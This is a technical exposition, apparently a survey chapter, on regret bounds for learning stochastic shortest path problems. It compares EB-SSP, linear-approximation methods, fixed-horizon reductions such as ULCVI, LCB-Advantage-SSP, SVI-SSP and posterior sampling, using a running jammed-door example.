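Every action now has some chance of reaching the goal, so every policy is proper in the model, even "always wait". Value iteration also has the shrinking property that it generally lacks in SSPs. If two guesses for the remaining costs differ by at most $\Delta$, then after one update they differ by at most $(1-\nu)\Delta$, where $\nu$ is the smallest goal probability of any action in the model. This is because the difference matters only if the agent has not reached the goal after the next step. If the agent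 has taken no action more than 64 times in any state, $\nu$ is at least $1/65$, and about 400 updates reduce an error of 5 to 0.01.

Adding a chance of $1/(n+1)$ of reaching the goal at each step has the same effect as a discount factor of $n/(n+1)$. Unlike a fixed discount factor, this one approaches 1 as the agent collects data, so the distortion fades. The added chance lowers the predicted remaining cost by at most $B_\star/(n+1)$ at each step. The total effect grows logarithmically with the number of visits, and the sum of $1/(n+1)$ over a million visits is about 14.

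### The door without a bonus

Suppose the agent knows that trying has an expected cost of 5 but has never waited. After $n$ waits, the modified model gives the door a $1/(n+1)$ chance of opening at each wait, so waiting until it opens appears to cost $0.1(n+1)$. Under the doubling rule, EB-SSP replans after 32 waits, when this apparent cost is 3.3, and the agent keeps waiting. It replans again after 64 waits, when the apparent cost is 6.5. This exceeds 5, so the agent starts trying, having spent 6.4 on waiting.

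All 64 waits can fall within one episode, so EB-SSP replans immediately. MVP, the fixed-horizon algorithm it adapts, changes its policy only after the current episode ends, which might never happen at the door.

The imaginary trips also help an agent that has never seen a try succeed. After $n$ failed tries, trying appears to cost $n+1$. Each failed try raises this apparent cost ten times as much as each wait raises the apparent cost of waiting. The agent therefore alternates between the two actions, incurring roughly similar total costs from each, until a try succeeds. Unlike the agent in the second section, it can't get stuck waiting.

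However, one imaginary success does not always make the agent optimistic enough. Take the slow and fast actions from the first section, with expected total costs of 1 and 2. If the first 32 uses of the slow action all fail, which happens with probability 0.034, its estimated cost is 3.3. An agent that knows the value of the fast action then switches to it permanently, because the fast action always reaches the goal and produces no new data about the slow one. The agent's expected cost is then 1 higher per episode than with the slow action, so its regret grows linearly.

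### What the bonus pays for

To prevent this, EB-SSP subtracts an exploration bonus. In each round of planning it sets

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max\Big\{\min_a \Big[\hat c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s'\mid s,a)V(s') - b(V,s,a)\Big],\; 0\Big\},$$

where $\hat c(s,a)$ is an average of observed costs. The bonus is

$$b = \max\left\{6\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\cdot\iota}{n}},\; \frac{36B\iota}{n}\right\} + 2\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat c\,\iota}{n}} + \frac{2\sqrt2\,B\sqrt{(S+1)\,\iota}}{n}.$$

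The designer supplies $B \ge 1$, an upper bound on $B_\star$. $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of $V(s')$ over the next states $s'$ in the modified model. The factor $\iota = \ln(12SA(S+1)n^2/\delta)$ makes the bonus large enough for all states, actions and visit counts at once.

The maximum at the front accounts for errors in the observed frequencies. With high probability, the expected value of $V^\star$ after the next step, computed from these frequencies, is off by at most $2\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\cdot\iota/n}$ plus a term of order $B\iota/n$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of $V^\star$ under those frequencies. The term with $\hat c$ accounts for errors in the average cost, since EB-SSP also allows unknown and random costs.

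The last term compensates for the imaginary trip to the goal. That trip lowers the predicted cost, which is harmless for an optimistic plan. But it can also change the variance by up to $2B^2(S+1)/(n+1)$, which might make the variance-based part of the bonus too small.

The bonus complicates planning because it depends on $V$, which changes in every round. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove by induction that the plan never overestimates the optimal cost. The induction starts at $V = 0$, which is below $V^\star$, and each round must not push $V$ above $V^\star$. This requires the update to be monotone, meaning that raising $V$ in one state never lowers the result. But raising $V$ in one state can increase the variance and therefore the bonus, which can break monotonicity.

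The term $36B\iota/n$ solves this. The variance part of the bonus applies only when it exceeds $36B\iota/n$, which requires the standard deviation of $V$ to be above $6B\sqrt{\iota/n}$. Raising $V(s')$ by a small amount $x$ then raises the bonus by at most $\tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,x$, which is how much the expected remaining cost rises, so the update never falls. This is why 36 is the square of 6, the constant in the variance part. The same argument shows that the update still shrinks differences by a factor of $1-\nu$ when it includes the bonus.

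### The door with the full bonus

These constants lead to a high cost at the door. With $B = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, both actions start with a value of 0, and we assume the agent breaks the tie in favour of waiting. Waiting keeps its value of 0 as long as the bonus exceeds its cost of 0.1. After 65,536 waits the bonus is 0.1003, still slightly above that cost, so the agent keeps waiting until the next update, at 131,072 waits. The bonus is then 0.056, the predicted cost of waiting until the door opens jumps above 5,000, and the agent starts trying.

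By then it has spent about 13,100 on waiting, compared with 6.4 without the bonus and about 3,300 for Bernstein-SSP. Breaking the tie the other way only postpones these waits. After 8,192 tries, or about 1,600 episodes, trying has a positive value while waiting still has a value of 0, so the agent switches to waiting.

### The regret bound

If every step has a positive cost, the agent doesn't need to know the smallest one, $c_{\min}$. With $B = B_\star \ge 1$, EB-SSP has, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a regret of

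$$R_K = O\!\left(B_\star\sqrt{SAK}\,L + B_\star S^2A\,L^2\right), \qquad L = \log\frac{KB_\star SA}{c_{\min}\delta}.$$

The leading term matches, up to logarithmic factors, the lower bound that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020. In the door example, the lower-order term $B_\star S^2A$ is 10, so nearly all of the 13,100 comes from the logarithms and the constants omitted from the $O$ notation.

The proof that episodes end resembles the one for Bernstein-SSP. Without constants and logarithms, the total cost $C$ satisfies

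$$C \;\le\; KV^\star(s_{\text{init}}) + \sqrt{B_\star SA\,C} + B_\star S^2A,$$

and a very large $C$ violates this inequality. The number of steps appears only inside the logarithms, because the total variance of the predicted remaining costs is at most of order $B_\star C$ plus smaller terms, however many steps the agent takes.

To see why, write the variance at one step as the expected value of $V(s')^2$ minus $m^2$, where $m$ is the expected value of $V(s')$. Now replace the expected square with the square in the state the agent actually reaches. Most of those squares cancel along the agent's path, and what remains at each step is

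$$V(s)^2 - m^2 = \big(V(s)-m\big)\big(V(s)+m\big).$$

The first factor is roughly at most the cost of the step, and the second is at most $2B_\star$. The sum over all steps is therefore at most about $2B_\star C$. For the slow action, the variance per step is 0.09 and the per-step limit is 0.2. The replacement introduces another random error, whose size depends on the variance of $V^2$. The proof bounds that variance using $V^4$ and continues the same way for higher powers.

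### What "horizon-free" means

An SSP has no fixed horizon, so Tarbouriech and colleagues use $T_\star$ in place of one. They call a regret bound horizon-free if it depends on $T_\star$ at most logarithmically. The bound above is horizon-free because $T_\star$ enters only through $B_\star/c_{\min}$, inside the logarithm.

This matters when reaching the goal has a low total cost but takes many steps. In the paper's example, the best policy moves through a loop of zero-cost steps, leaves it with a small probability $p$ each time around, and then incurs a cost of 1 to reach the goal. So $B_\star = 1$, while $T_\star$ is of order $S/p$, or about 10,000 steps for ten states and $p = 0.001$. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues cut the task into pieces of fixed length and proved a bound with a lower-order term of $T_\star^4S^2A$. In this example, the factor $T_\star^4$ is about $10^{16}$, whereas the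 corresponding factor for EB-SSP is 1.

This task has zero-cost steps, so $c_{\min} = 0$. The agent can again raise very small costs to some $\eta$, which can be tiny because $c_{\min}$ appears only in a logarithm. Setting $\eta = 1/K^2$ adds only about $T_\star/K$ to the regret.

A horizon-free bound limits cost but not time. Suppose each wait at the door costs one millionth instead of 0.1. The same calculation as before shows that EB-SSP stops waiting after about 17 billion waits, at a total cost of about 17,200. That is less than a third more than before, but at one step per second the waits would take more than 500 years.

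### State spaces too large for a table

EB-SSP keeps separate estimates for every state and action, and its regret grows with the number of both. A robot with a million states could not visit them all. Linear function approximation replaces the separate estimates with $d$ unknown numbers, where $d$ can be much smaller than the number of states.

In a linear mixture SSP, the designer supplies $d$ known functions $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$, and the true transition model is a weighted sum of them:

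$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s' \mid s,a) + \dots + \theta_d\,\phi_d(s' \mid s,a).$$

The agent has to learn only the weights $\theta$. The door fits this form with $d = 2$. A try always works in one known model and never works in the other, and the real door mixes the two models with weights 0.2 and 0.8.

*Learning Stochastic Shortest Path with Linear Function Approximation* (Min, He and colleagues, 2021) keeps planning finite with a method much like EB-SSP's. Its algorithms search a confidence set of weights for the lowest predicted cost and multiply the predicted remaining cost by $1-q$ in each round, with $q = 1/t$ after $t$ steps of learning. This is as if the task had a $1/t$ chance of ending after each step. The chance depends on the agent's total experience because an agent that learns shared weights doesn't need separate visit counts.

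The choice of $q$ and the replanning rule together keep the total error from each plan to at most about $B_\star$. The agent replans no later than when its total number of steps has doubled, so a plan made at step $t$ lasts at most about $t$ further steps, and each of those steps adds an error of at most about $B_\star/t$.

The agent also replans when it has gained enough information about the weights, which it judges by whether the determinant of a matrix built from the observed features has doubled. (In the tabular case, the equivalent quantity is the product of the visit counts.) This rule alone is not enough, because the agent could follow a policy forever without learning anything more about the weights. Replanning whenever the total time doubles eventually interrupts any such policy.

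The regret of their better algorithm, LEVIS⁺, grows like $dB_\star\sqrt{K/c_{\min}}$. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $dB_\star\sqrt{K}$. The two bounds differ by a factor of $1/\sqrt{c_{\min}}$, which is about 3 at the door but 1,000 if a wait costs one millionth. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Learning Linear Mixture Stochastic Shortest Path* (Di, He and colleagues, 2023) removes this factor, up to logarithms, using the same $1-q$ device.

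The algorithm LEVIS⁺⁺ fits the weights by a regression that gives less weight to noisy or uncertain observations. To estimate how noisy each observation is, it runs a second regression that predicts $V^2$ and uses the result to derive the variance of $V$. A third regression, on $V^4$, gives the variance of $V^2$, and so on. The number of levels is $\log_2(5B/c_{\min})$, which is about 8 at the door and 25 if a wait costs one millionth. The smallest cost therefore affects the regret only logarithmically, but the agent must know $c_{\min}$ or $T_\star$ in advance.

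In a linear MDP, the agent knows less because the designer supplies $d$ features for each state and action but no candidate transition models. Costs and transition probabilities are assumed to be linear in these features, with unknown coefficients for every possible next state. The expected cost of taking an action and then acting optimally is then also linear in the features, so the agent can learn its $d$ coefficients without building a transition model.

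*Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Linear Function Approximation* (Vial, Parulekar and colleagues, 2022) gave the first computationally efficient algorithm for this setting. Its regret over $K$ episodes grows like $K^{5/6}$. For a million episodes, that is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{K}$. *Improved No-Regret Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path with Linear MDP* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2021) reached $\sqrt{K}$ regret with an efficient algorithm that divides the task into pieces of fixed length, so that planning always stops after a fixed number of rounds. This algorithm's regret still depends on $T_\star$. A second algorithm in the same paper removes that dependence by solving a global optimisation problem over confidence sets, but it is inefficient.

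The table gives the regret of these algorithms without logarithms.

| Source | Setting | What the algorithm does to plan | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | linear mixture | adds a chance of $1/t$ that the task ends | $dB_\star\sqrt{K/c_{\min}}$ |
| Di and colleagues | linear mixture | the same | $dB_\star\sqrt{K} + d^2B_\star$ |
| Chen and colleagues | linear MDP | plans a fixed number of steps ahead | $\sqrt{d^3B_\star^2T_\star K}$ |
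| Chen and colleagues | linear MDP | solves a global optimisation problem | $d^{3.5}B_\star\sqrt{K}$ |

With a million states, four actions and $d = 50$, the factor $\sqrt{SA}$ in EB-SSP's leading term is 2,000, compared with 50 for LEVIS⁺⁺. The difference is much larger in the lower-order terms, where EB-SSP's factor $S^2A$ is 4 trillion and LEVIS⁺⁺'s factor $d^2$ is 2,500.

These savings depend on the linear form being exactly right. If both of the designer's models wrongly let the door open by itself, as the simulator in the second section did, no valid mixture of them can describe a door that never opens by itself, so the agent may wait forever. A table-based agent would eventually correct this mistake, because its model can represent any transition probabilities.

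### When every episode is a different task

So far, the transition model has been the same in every episode. *Regret Guarantees for Linear Contextual Stochastic Shortest Path* (Polikar and Cohen, 2025) studies an agent that faces a new SSP in each episode, much as a doctor treats patients who respond differently to the same drug. Before each episode, the agent observes a context $x$, a list of $d$ non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The transition model is a mixture of $d$ base models weighted by these numbers, and expected costs mix in the same way. Unlike in a linear mixture SSP, where the agent knows the base models and learns the weights, here it has to learn the base models.

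The danger is that an agent with plenty of experience may meet a context that its experience does not cover. Say there are two types of door, stiff and loose, and the agent has tried 10,000 stiff ones, each with context $(1,0)$. Its uncertainty about an action in context $x$ is proportional to

$$\sqrt{x^\top M^{-1}x}, \qquad M = I + \sum x_i x_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the contexts $x_i$ in which it has taken that action in that state. For another stiff door this is 0.01, for a loose one it is 1, and for an even mixture of the two it is 0.5.

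LR-CSSP follows the approach of Cohen and colleagues from 2020, replanning when the agent reaches the goal or meets an unknown state-action pair. But whether a pair counts as known now depends on the context, because its uncertainty in that context must be below a threshold of order $c_{\min}/B_\star$, with further factors for $S$ and $d$. Trying a door can therefore be known at one door and unknown at the next, and an adversary who picks the contexts can make it alternate between the two.

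Even so, the adversary can't do this forever, because each visit to an unknown pair adds data in a direction where the agent had little, and there are only $d$ independent directions. The squared uncertainties over all visits to a pair add up to at most about $2d$ times a logarithm. Each visit made while the pair is unknown contributes at least the square of the threshold, so there can be at most about $d^2S^2B_\star^2/c_{\min}^2$ such visits, up to logarithmic factors. The cost between replans is also bounded, so with high probability every episode ends, even if no context repeats.

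When all costs are positive, the regret grows like $\sqrt{d^2S^3AB_\star^3K/c_{\min}}$. The method still needs a table of states, so it can handle an unlimited number of tasks, but not very large ones. If some steps have zero cost, Polikar and Cohen raise every cost below $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, which adds $\epsilon T_\star K$ to the regret and replaces $c_{\min}$ with $\epsilon$ in the bound. The sum of $\epsilon K$ and $\sqrt{K/\epsilon}$ is smallest when $\epsilon$ is of order $K^{-1/3}$, so the regret grows like $K^{2/3}$. For a million episodes, $K^{2/3}$ is 10,000, ten times $\sqrt{K}$.

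## Can an open-ended task be cut into pieces of fixed length?

When an agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, it works backwards from the last step, one round per step, so planning always finishes and needs no imaginary trips to the goal. Many good learning algorithms also exist for fixed-horizon problems, and it would be convenient to cut an SSP into pieces of $H$ steps and use one of these algorithms on the pieces. However, a deadline can make waiting look best, as the 30-step deadline did at the jammed door.

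Cohen and colleagues (2021) solve this by making each piece last $H = 8T_\star\log(8K)$ steps and adding a terminal cost of $8B_\star$ to any piece that ends away from the goal. The agent never incurs this terminal cost, which appears only in the records given to the learning algorithm. If the agent reaches the goal early, the algorithm treats it as staying there at zero cost until the piece ends, and the next episode begins. Otherwise, the next piece starts from wherever the agent is.

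In the door example, with $K = 100$ episodes, $H$ is about 268 and the terminal cost is 40. Waiting through a whole piece costs $26.8 + 40$, or about 67. Trying costs about 5 on average, and the terminal cost adds almost nothing to this because 268 tries almost never all fail. Even with one step left, trying costs $1 + 0.8\cdot 40 = 33$ on average and waiting costs 40.1, so the best plan never switches to waiting.

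### Two ways to cut badly

Without the terminal cost, waiting can cost less than trying even when the deadline is long. If each wait costs 0.01, 268 waits cost 2.68, while trying costs 5, so the agent never gets through the door. The terminal cost raises the total for waiting to 42.68, so the agent tries, and it would do so even if each wait cost nothing.

A horizon that is too short causes a different error. The slow and fast actions from the first section have expected total costs of 1 and 2, so $B_\star = 1$ and the terminal cost is 8. If $H = 5$, the slow action misses the deadline with probability 0.59. Including the terminal cost, its expected cost is 5.1, compared with 2.2 for the fast action. The agent therefore always uses the fast action, however much data it has, and incurs an expected excess cost of 1 in every episode, so its regret grows linearly.

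With $H = 20$, the best plan uses the slow action for 15 steps and the fast one for the last five. The excess falls to about 0.2 per episode, but regret is still linear. Any fixed $H$ leaves some excess, so the formula for $H$ includes $\log(8K)$, which makes $H$ large enough that the best policy misses the deadline with probability at most $1/(8K)$. The terminal cost then adds at most $B_\star/K$ to that policy's expected cost per episode, or $B_\star$ over all $K$ episodes. For the slow and fast actions and $K = 100$, $H$ is 535, and the agent almost never reaches the last five steps.

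### Why the regret carries over

An episode may take several pieces, and the fixed-horizon algorithm compares each piece with the best plan from that piece's starting state. This could hide regret, since an agent that ends one piece in a bad state is held to an easier standard in the next.

The terminal cost prevents that. Suppose the agent waits at the door for one whole piece, then gets through in the next at a cost of 5. Its real total cost is 31.8, which is 26.8 too much. In the algorithm's records, the first piece cost 66.8 when 5 was possible, so the recorded regret is 61.8. In general, the best plan for the next piece costs at most $2B_\star$ from any state, and the algorithm has already recorded $8B_\star$ for the failure. The real regret is therefore at most the regret over all pieces plus $B_\star$.

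This bound is useful only if the number of pieces $M$ is finite. A fixed-horizon algorithm might guarantee regret of order $\sqrt{M}$, but $M$ is infinite if an episode never ends.

### What the fixed-horizon algorithm must provide

Cohen and colleagues bound $M$ for algorithms that they call admissible. With high probability, such an algorithm has to meet four conditions:

- Its regret bound holds for any number of pieces, without knowing that number in advance, and for any starting states.
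- It takes the action with the lowest estimated cost.
- Its estimate of the optimal remaining cost is never too high.
- Once it has visited a state-action pair about $\omega$ times (times a logarithm), its cost estimate is within $B_\star/H$ of the truth, and its transition probabilities differ from the true ones by less than $1/(9H)$ in total.

The number $\omega$ depends on the algorithm. Most optimistic algorithms for fixed horizons, including UCBVI and EULER, already satisfy these conditions. The last condition is strict, and at the door it requires transition probabilities accurate to about 0.0004.

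### Counting the pieces

The proof again separates known pairs from unknown ones, using the visit count in the last condition as the threshold. It shows that every piece has at least a 50% chance of reaching the goal or an unknown pair.

1. Optimism limits the planned cost of a piece to the best possible cost, which is at most $2B_\star$.
2. As long as the agent uses only known pairs, cost errors of $B_\star/H$ over $H$ steps add at most $B_\star$. Remaining costs never exceed $9B_\star$, so transition errors of $1/(9H)$ per step also add at most $B_\star$.
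3. The true expected cost up to the goal or an unknown pair, including any terminal cost, is therefore at most $4B_\star$. By Markov's inequality, the cost reaches $8B_\star$ with probability at most $1/2$.
4. A piece that reaches neither the goal nor an unknown pair always costs at least $8B_\star$, because it incurs the terminal cost.

The agent reaches the goal $K$ times, and it can visit unknown pairs only about $SA\omega$ times before they all become known. With a chance of at least one half per piece, the expected number of pieces is about twice the sum of these. Allowing for bad luck roughly doubles it again, and the result is

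$$M \;\le\; 4K + 4\cdot 10^4\, SA\,\omega \log\frac{KT_\star SA\,\omega}{\delta}.$$

Each piece has at most $H$ steps, so the total number of steps is finite and every episode ends. This argument does not require positive costs.

This bound also limits time, unlike EB-SSP's horizon-free bound, because the number of steps does not depend on the smallest cost. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the designer choose a value $x$ to use in place of $T_\star$. The agent then takes about $xK$ steps plus a term independent of $K$, up to logarithmic factors, and its regret is bounded relative to the best policy that needs at most $x$ expected steps from any state.

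### ULCVI and its regret

Cohen and colleagues use ULCVI (Upper Lower Confidence Value Iteration) within each piece. It computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost for every state and every step of the piece, and chooses actions using the optimistic one. The exploration bonus includes a small multiple of the gap between the two estimates. ULCVI replans only between pieces, and only after some visit count has doubled.

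With probability at least $1-\delta$, the combined method has regret

$$R_K = \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{(B_\star^2 + B_\star)\,SAK} \;+\; \frac{T_\star^5}{B_\star^2}\,S^2A\right).$$

When $B_\star \ge 1$, the leading term is of order $B_\star\sqrt{SAK}$, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. It does not grow with $H$, even though an arbitrary policy can incur a cost of $H$ in one piece, because the cost until the agent reaches the goal or an unknown pair has a mean square of order $B_\star^2 + B_\star$, however long the piece is.

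Cohen and colleagues credit starting a new piece every $H$ steps with removing the extra factor of $\sqrt S$. Chen and colleagues, working earlier in the adversarial setting, had used a single piece per episode and then switched to the fast policy.

For a single episode, the theorem implies that the agent reaches the goal within $\tilde O(T_\star^5B_\star^{-2}S^2A)$ steps. The fifth power comes from multiplying the number of visits ULCVI needs, which grows like $H^4$, by the $H$ steps in a piece. In the door example, the expression is 250 without constants and logarithms, but these make a large difference. For $K = 1$, $H$ is 84, and replacing $T_\star = 5$ with 84 already gives more than 300 million steps.

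Later papers, including *OPSRL-SSP*, list the second term of the regret bound as $T_\star^4S^2A$, which can differ greatly from the term in the theorem. In the task with a long zero-cost loop, where $B_\star = 1$ and $T_\star = 10{,}000$, the theorem's factor is $10^{20}$, while $T_\star^4$ is $10^{16}$. In the door example, the theorem's factor is the smaller one, at 125 compared with 625.

ULCVI's bonus contains a term proportional to $H^3/n$ after $n$ visits. At the door with $K = 100$, the bonus for an action that the agent has used 1,000 times still exceeds a million. Real costs hardly affect the plan at that stage, so the agent picks the action it has used less. Over 100 episodes it spends roughly 500 steps on each action, so waiting adds about 50 to a total cost of about 500. This adds much less cost than 131,072 waits in a row, but regret still grows linearly and would do so for billions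 of steps.

### A simpler way to count

Chen and colleagues found a shorter proof in their work on linear MDPs that needs only the first of the four conditions. They use pieces of at least $4T_\star\ln(4K)$ steps and a terminal cost of $2B_\star$. For the door and $K = 100$, that gives 120 steps and a terminal cost of 10. Waiting through a piece then costs 22, which adds 17 to the regret because a cost of 5 was possible. Suppose the fixed-horizon algorithm guarantees a regret of at most $50\sqrt m$ after any number $m$ of pieces. It cannot wait through all of the first nine pieces, because its regret would be 153, above the guaranteed maximum of 150.

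The same argument applies in general. A failed piece costs at least $2B_\star$, while the best plan costs at most $1.5B_\star$, so each failure adds at least $B_\star/2$ to the regret. Each successful piece can offset at most $1.5B_\star$ of that regret, and there are only $K$ of them. If failures kept accumulating, the regret would grow in proportion to their number and eventually exceed any bound of order $\sqrt M$.

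This proof does not depend on the internal details of the learning algorithm. If a variant of EB-SSP is run on the pieces, the regret is of order $B_\star\sqrt{SAK} + B_\star S^2A$, with no power of $T_\star$. So cutting the task does not force the factor $T_\star^5$, which comes from ULCVI and its analysis. The proof also works without a table of states, and Chen and colleagues used this to obtain their efficient algorithm for linear MDPs.

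Cutting the task into pieces can still shrink the difference in expected cost between a good action and a bad one. In the real task, starting with the fast action costs 1.5 in expectation and starting with the slow one costs 1, if the agent continues optimally. With one step left in a piece and a terminal cost of 2, the expected costs are 2 and 1.9. The gap falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and a smaller gap takes more data to detect. Chen and colleagues therefore lengthen the pieces to order $B_\star/c_{\min}$, up to logarithms, so that the first half of each piece closely resembles the real task. A nearly optimal agent rarely reaches the second half. With this change, expected regret grows only like a power of $\log K$, though it also grows as the gap between the best and second-best actions shrinks. The result can hold only in expectation, because chance alone makes the actual cost vary by about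 $\sqrt K$.

### A cut that exists only in the proof

An agent that cuts its task into fixed-length pieces has to store a separate plan for every step of a piece. Its behaviour also depends on how many steps are left, even though the best policy for an SSP does not. Chen and colleagues avoid both problems with what they call implicit finite-horizon approximation. Their agent keeps one estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, always takes the action with the lowest estimate, and uses no pieces or terminal costs. The fixed horizon appears only in the proof of the regret bound.

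The proof uses $Q_h^\star(s,a)$, the lowest expected cost of $h$ steps that begin with action $a$ in state $s$, after which an imaginary agent jumps to the goal at no further cost. Value iteration produces these values when it starts from zero. They never exceed the true optimal cost $Q^\star$, and since every step costs at least $c_{\min}$, they approach it as $h$ grows. At the door, where the optimal cost is 5, the 56-step value is at least 4.95. The paper's general formula, $H \ge \frac{4B_\star}{c_{\min}}\ln\frac{2}{\beta} + 1$ for an error of $\beta B_\star$, requires 1,061 steps.

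Let $E_h$ be the total amount by which the agent's estimates fall short of $Q_h^\star$, added up over every step it takes. An algorithm fits the method if its estimates are optimistic and the errors satisfy

$$E_h \;\le\; \xi + \Big(1 + \frac{d}{H}\Big)E_{h-1},$$

where $\xi$ is roughly the sum of all exploration bonuses and $d$ is a small constant. In an SSP, this chain of errors would have no natural end. With $Q_h^\star$ it ends after $H$ links, because $Q_0^\star = 0$ and so $E_0 = 0$. The factor $(1+d/H)^H$ stays below $e^d$, which gives $E_H \le e^d H\xi$.

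That still contains a factor of $H$, which would spoil the regret bound. But the same inequality also holds for the true $Q^\star$ and $V^\star$, and rearranging it gives

$$\sum_t \big(Q^\star(s_t,a_t) - V^\star(s_t)\big) \;\le\; \xi + \frac{d}{H}\sum_t \big(V^\star(s_t) - Q_t(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

where $Q_t$ is the estimate at step $t$. The left side is the expected cost of all the agent's suboptimal choices, which is its regret apart from luck. The last sum is at most $E_H$ plus a small approximation error, so the factor $1/H$ cancels the $H$. What remains is of order $\xi$.

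For both of the paper's algorithms, $\xi$ grows like $\sqrt{B_\star SA\,C}$, where $C$ is the total cost. A very large $C$ would contradict the resulting bound, as with Bernstein-SSP. To show that each algorithm halts, Chen and colleagues imagine stopping it after $T'$ steps, prove a bound that does not depend on $T'$, and then let $T'$ go to infinity.

### Learning without a transition model

LCB-Advantage-SSP, the first of the two algorithms, is model-free. For each state and action, it keeps running averages of the estimated remaining cost at the next state, rather than recording which states follow which actions. It was the first model-free method with a regret bound for SSPs.

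These averages go out of date because the estimates change as the agent learns. The algorithm therefore divides the visits to each pair into stages, each about $1 + 1/H$ times as long as the last, and starts a new average in each stage. But a stage contains only about $1/H$ of the data, and using so little would multiply the leading term by $\sqrt H$.

To avoid this, the algorithm splits the remaining cost into a reference value and a correction. The reference is an older estimate. The algorithm refreshes it each time the number of visits to the state doubles, then freezes it once the visits reach a threshold. It can average the reference over all its data. It has to estimate the correction from recent data, but the correction is small, so a small sample is enough.

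The algorithm needs memory of order $SA$ and a constant amount of computation per step. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, it stores tens of thousands of numbers, while a full transition model can need up to 10 million. The drawback is a lower-order term of $B_\star^5S^2A/c_{\min}^4$ in the regret bound, which is about 60 million in the door example. If some steps have zero cost, the designer has to raise their costs, and regret then grows like $K^{4/5}$. For a million episodes, $K^{4/5}$ is about 63 times $\sqrt K$.

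### Updating one entry at a time

The other algorithm, SVI-SSP (Sparse Value Iteration for SSP), does estimate the transition model, and it uses a bonus much like EB-SSP's. It updates only the entry for the action just taken, and only at the end of a stage, so it doesn't have to repeat value iteration over the whole table until the values converge, as EB-SSP does. Early stages last a single visit, which keeps powers of $H$ out of the regret.

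Its regret bound matches EB-SSP's. The table compares both implicit algorithms with the explicit method for $B_\star \ge 1$, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The computing times cover updates to the estimates and plans.

| Algorithm | Memory | Computing time | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULCVI with real pieces | $S^2A + T_\star S$ | $T_\star S^3A^2$ in total | $B_\star\sqrt{SAK} + T_\star^5B_\star^{-2}S^2A$ |
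| LCB-Advantage-SSP | $SA$ | constant per step | $B_\star\sqrt{SAK} + B_\star^5S^2A/c_{\min}^4$ |
| SVI-SSP | $S^2A$ | $B_\star S^2A/c_{\min}$ in total | $B_\star\sqrt{SAK} + B_\star S^2A$ |

The explicit method keeps one advantage when some steps cost zero. In that case, SVI-SSP has to raise the zero costs to about $1/K$, and its computing time grows with $K$. ULCVI needs no such change if the designer knows $T_\star$, and its total computing time grows only logarithmically with $K$.

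At the door, SVI-SSP's bonus shrinks slowly. If the agent breaks the initial tie in favour of waiting, then with $B = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$ it waits nearly a million times before it first tries. Most of this delay comes from a factor $\iota$, which the theory sets to about 380 at that point. Chen and colleagues tuned $\iota$ in their tests, using values such as 0.05. With that value the agent would wait about 130 times, but the proof would no longer apply.

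In those tests on a small grid and a small random environment, SVI-SSP had competitive regret and spent the least time on updates. On the grid, its updates took 0.14 seconds for 3,000 episodes, compared with 0.40 for LCB-Advantage-SSP and 22.8 for ULCVI. ULCVI was slow partly because the implementation computed a new policy in every episode, whereas the algorithm Cohen and colleagues describe replans only when a count doubles.

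Results on new problems depend heavily on the tuning. In the experiments in *OPSRL-SSP*, ULCVI and SVI-SSP both did well on two fixed environments with settings chosen for those environments. On the 20 random environments, average regret was 531 for LCB-Advantage-SSP, 940 for ULCVI and 2,152 for SVI-SSP, the highest of the eight algorithms. SVI-SSP has the best bound of the three, but that run used $\iota = 1$, twenty times the value that worked in the fixed random environment, so its result is better evidence about the size of the bonus than about one-entry updates.

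## Can the agent explore by sampling plausible models instead?

In posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, the agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over transition models that expresses the designer's beliefs before seeing any data. Each observed transition updates the prior to a posterior, which gives more weight to the models under which that transition was likely. The agent draws one model at random from the posterior, follows the best policy for that model, and later draws again. It does not use exploration bonuses or search for the most favourable model.

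Suppose the agent at the jammed door knows that trying has an expected cost of 5 and has a uniform prior over the probability that waiting succeeds. Waiting has a lower expected cost than trying in any model where it succeeds with probability above 0.02, since $0.1/0.02 = 5$. After $n$ failed waits, the agent draws such a model with probability $0.98^{n+1}$, which is 98% at the start, 52% after 31 waits and 0.6% after 255. The agent therefore waits less often as failed waits accumulate, and the designer doesn't have to set a constant to control this.

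Sampling also helps the agent recover from bad luck. In the choice between the slow and fast actions, an agent without a bonus could permanently abandon the slow action after 32 failures, even though it is better. Under a uniform prior, posterior sampling still draws a model in which the slow action is better 18% of the time ($0.95^{33}$), so the agent soon tries it again and collects the data that correct the mistake.

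### When to draw again

In fixed-horizon problems, the agent samples a model at the start of each episode. In the door example, an agent that did this would have a 98% chance of waiting forever in the first episode, because the sampled policy is proper in the sampled model but improper in the real environment.

Drawing a new model at every step would avoid this, but it can stop the agent from carrying out any plan. Suppose an agent is in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from either end, and knows that the exit is at one end but not which. It learns nothing new until it reaches an end, so if it draws at every step, it walks randomly and takes 100 steps on average to get there, compared with ten if it keeps to one draw.

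Jafarnia-Jahromi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Posterior sampling-based online learning for the stochastic shortest path model*, gave the first posterior-sampling algorithm for SSPs, PSRL-SSP. It keeps each draw for one epoch, which ends under either of two rules:

- The agent has taken some action in some state more than twice as often as at the start of the epoch.
- The agent has completed more episodes in this epoch than in the previous one.

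The first rule is the doubling rule, which interrupts improper policies. At the door, the agent draws a new model after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 waits, and so on. With the uniform prior, it waits about 35 times on average before its first try, at a cost of 3.5. If the try fails, the agent may draw again and go back to waiting, but after 511 waits, waiting is the better choice in only about one in 31,000 of the models it could draw.

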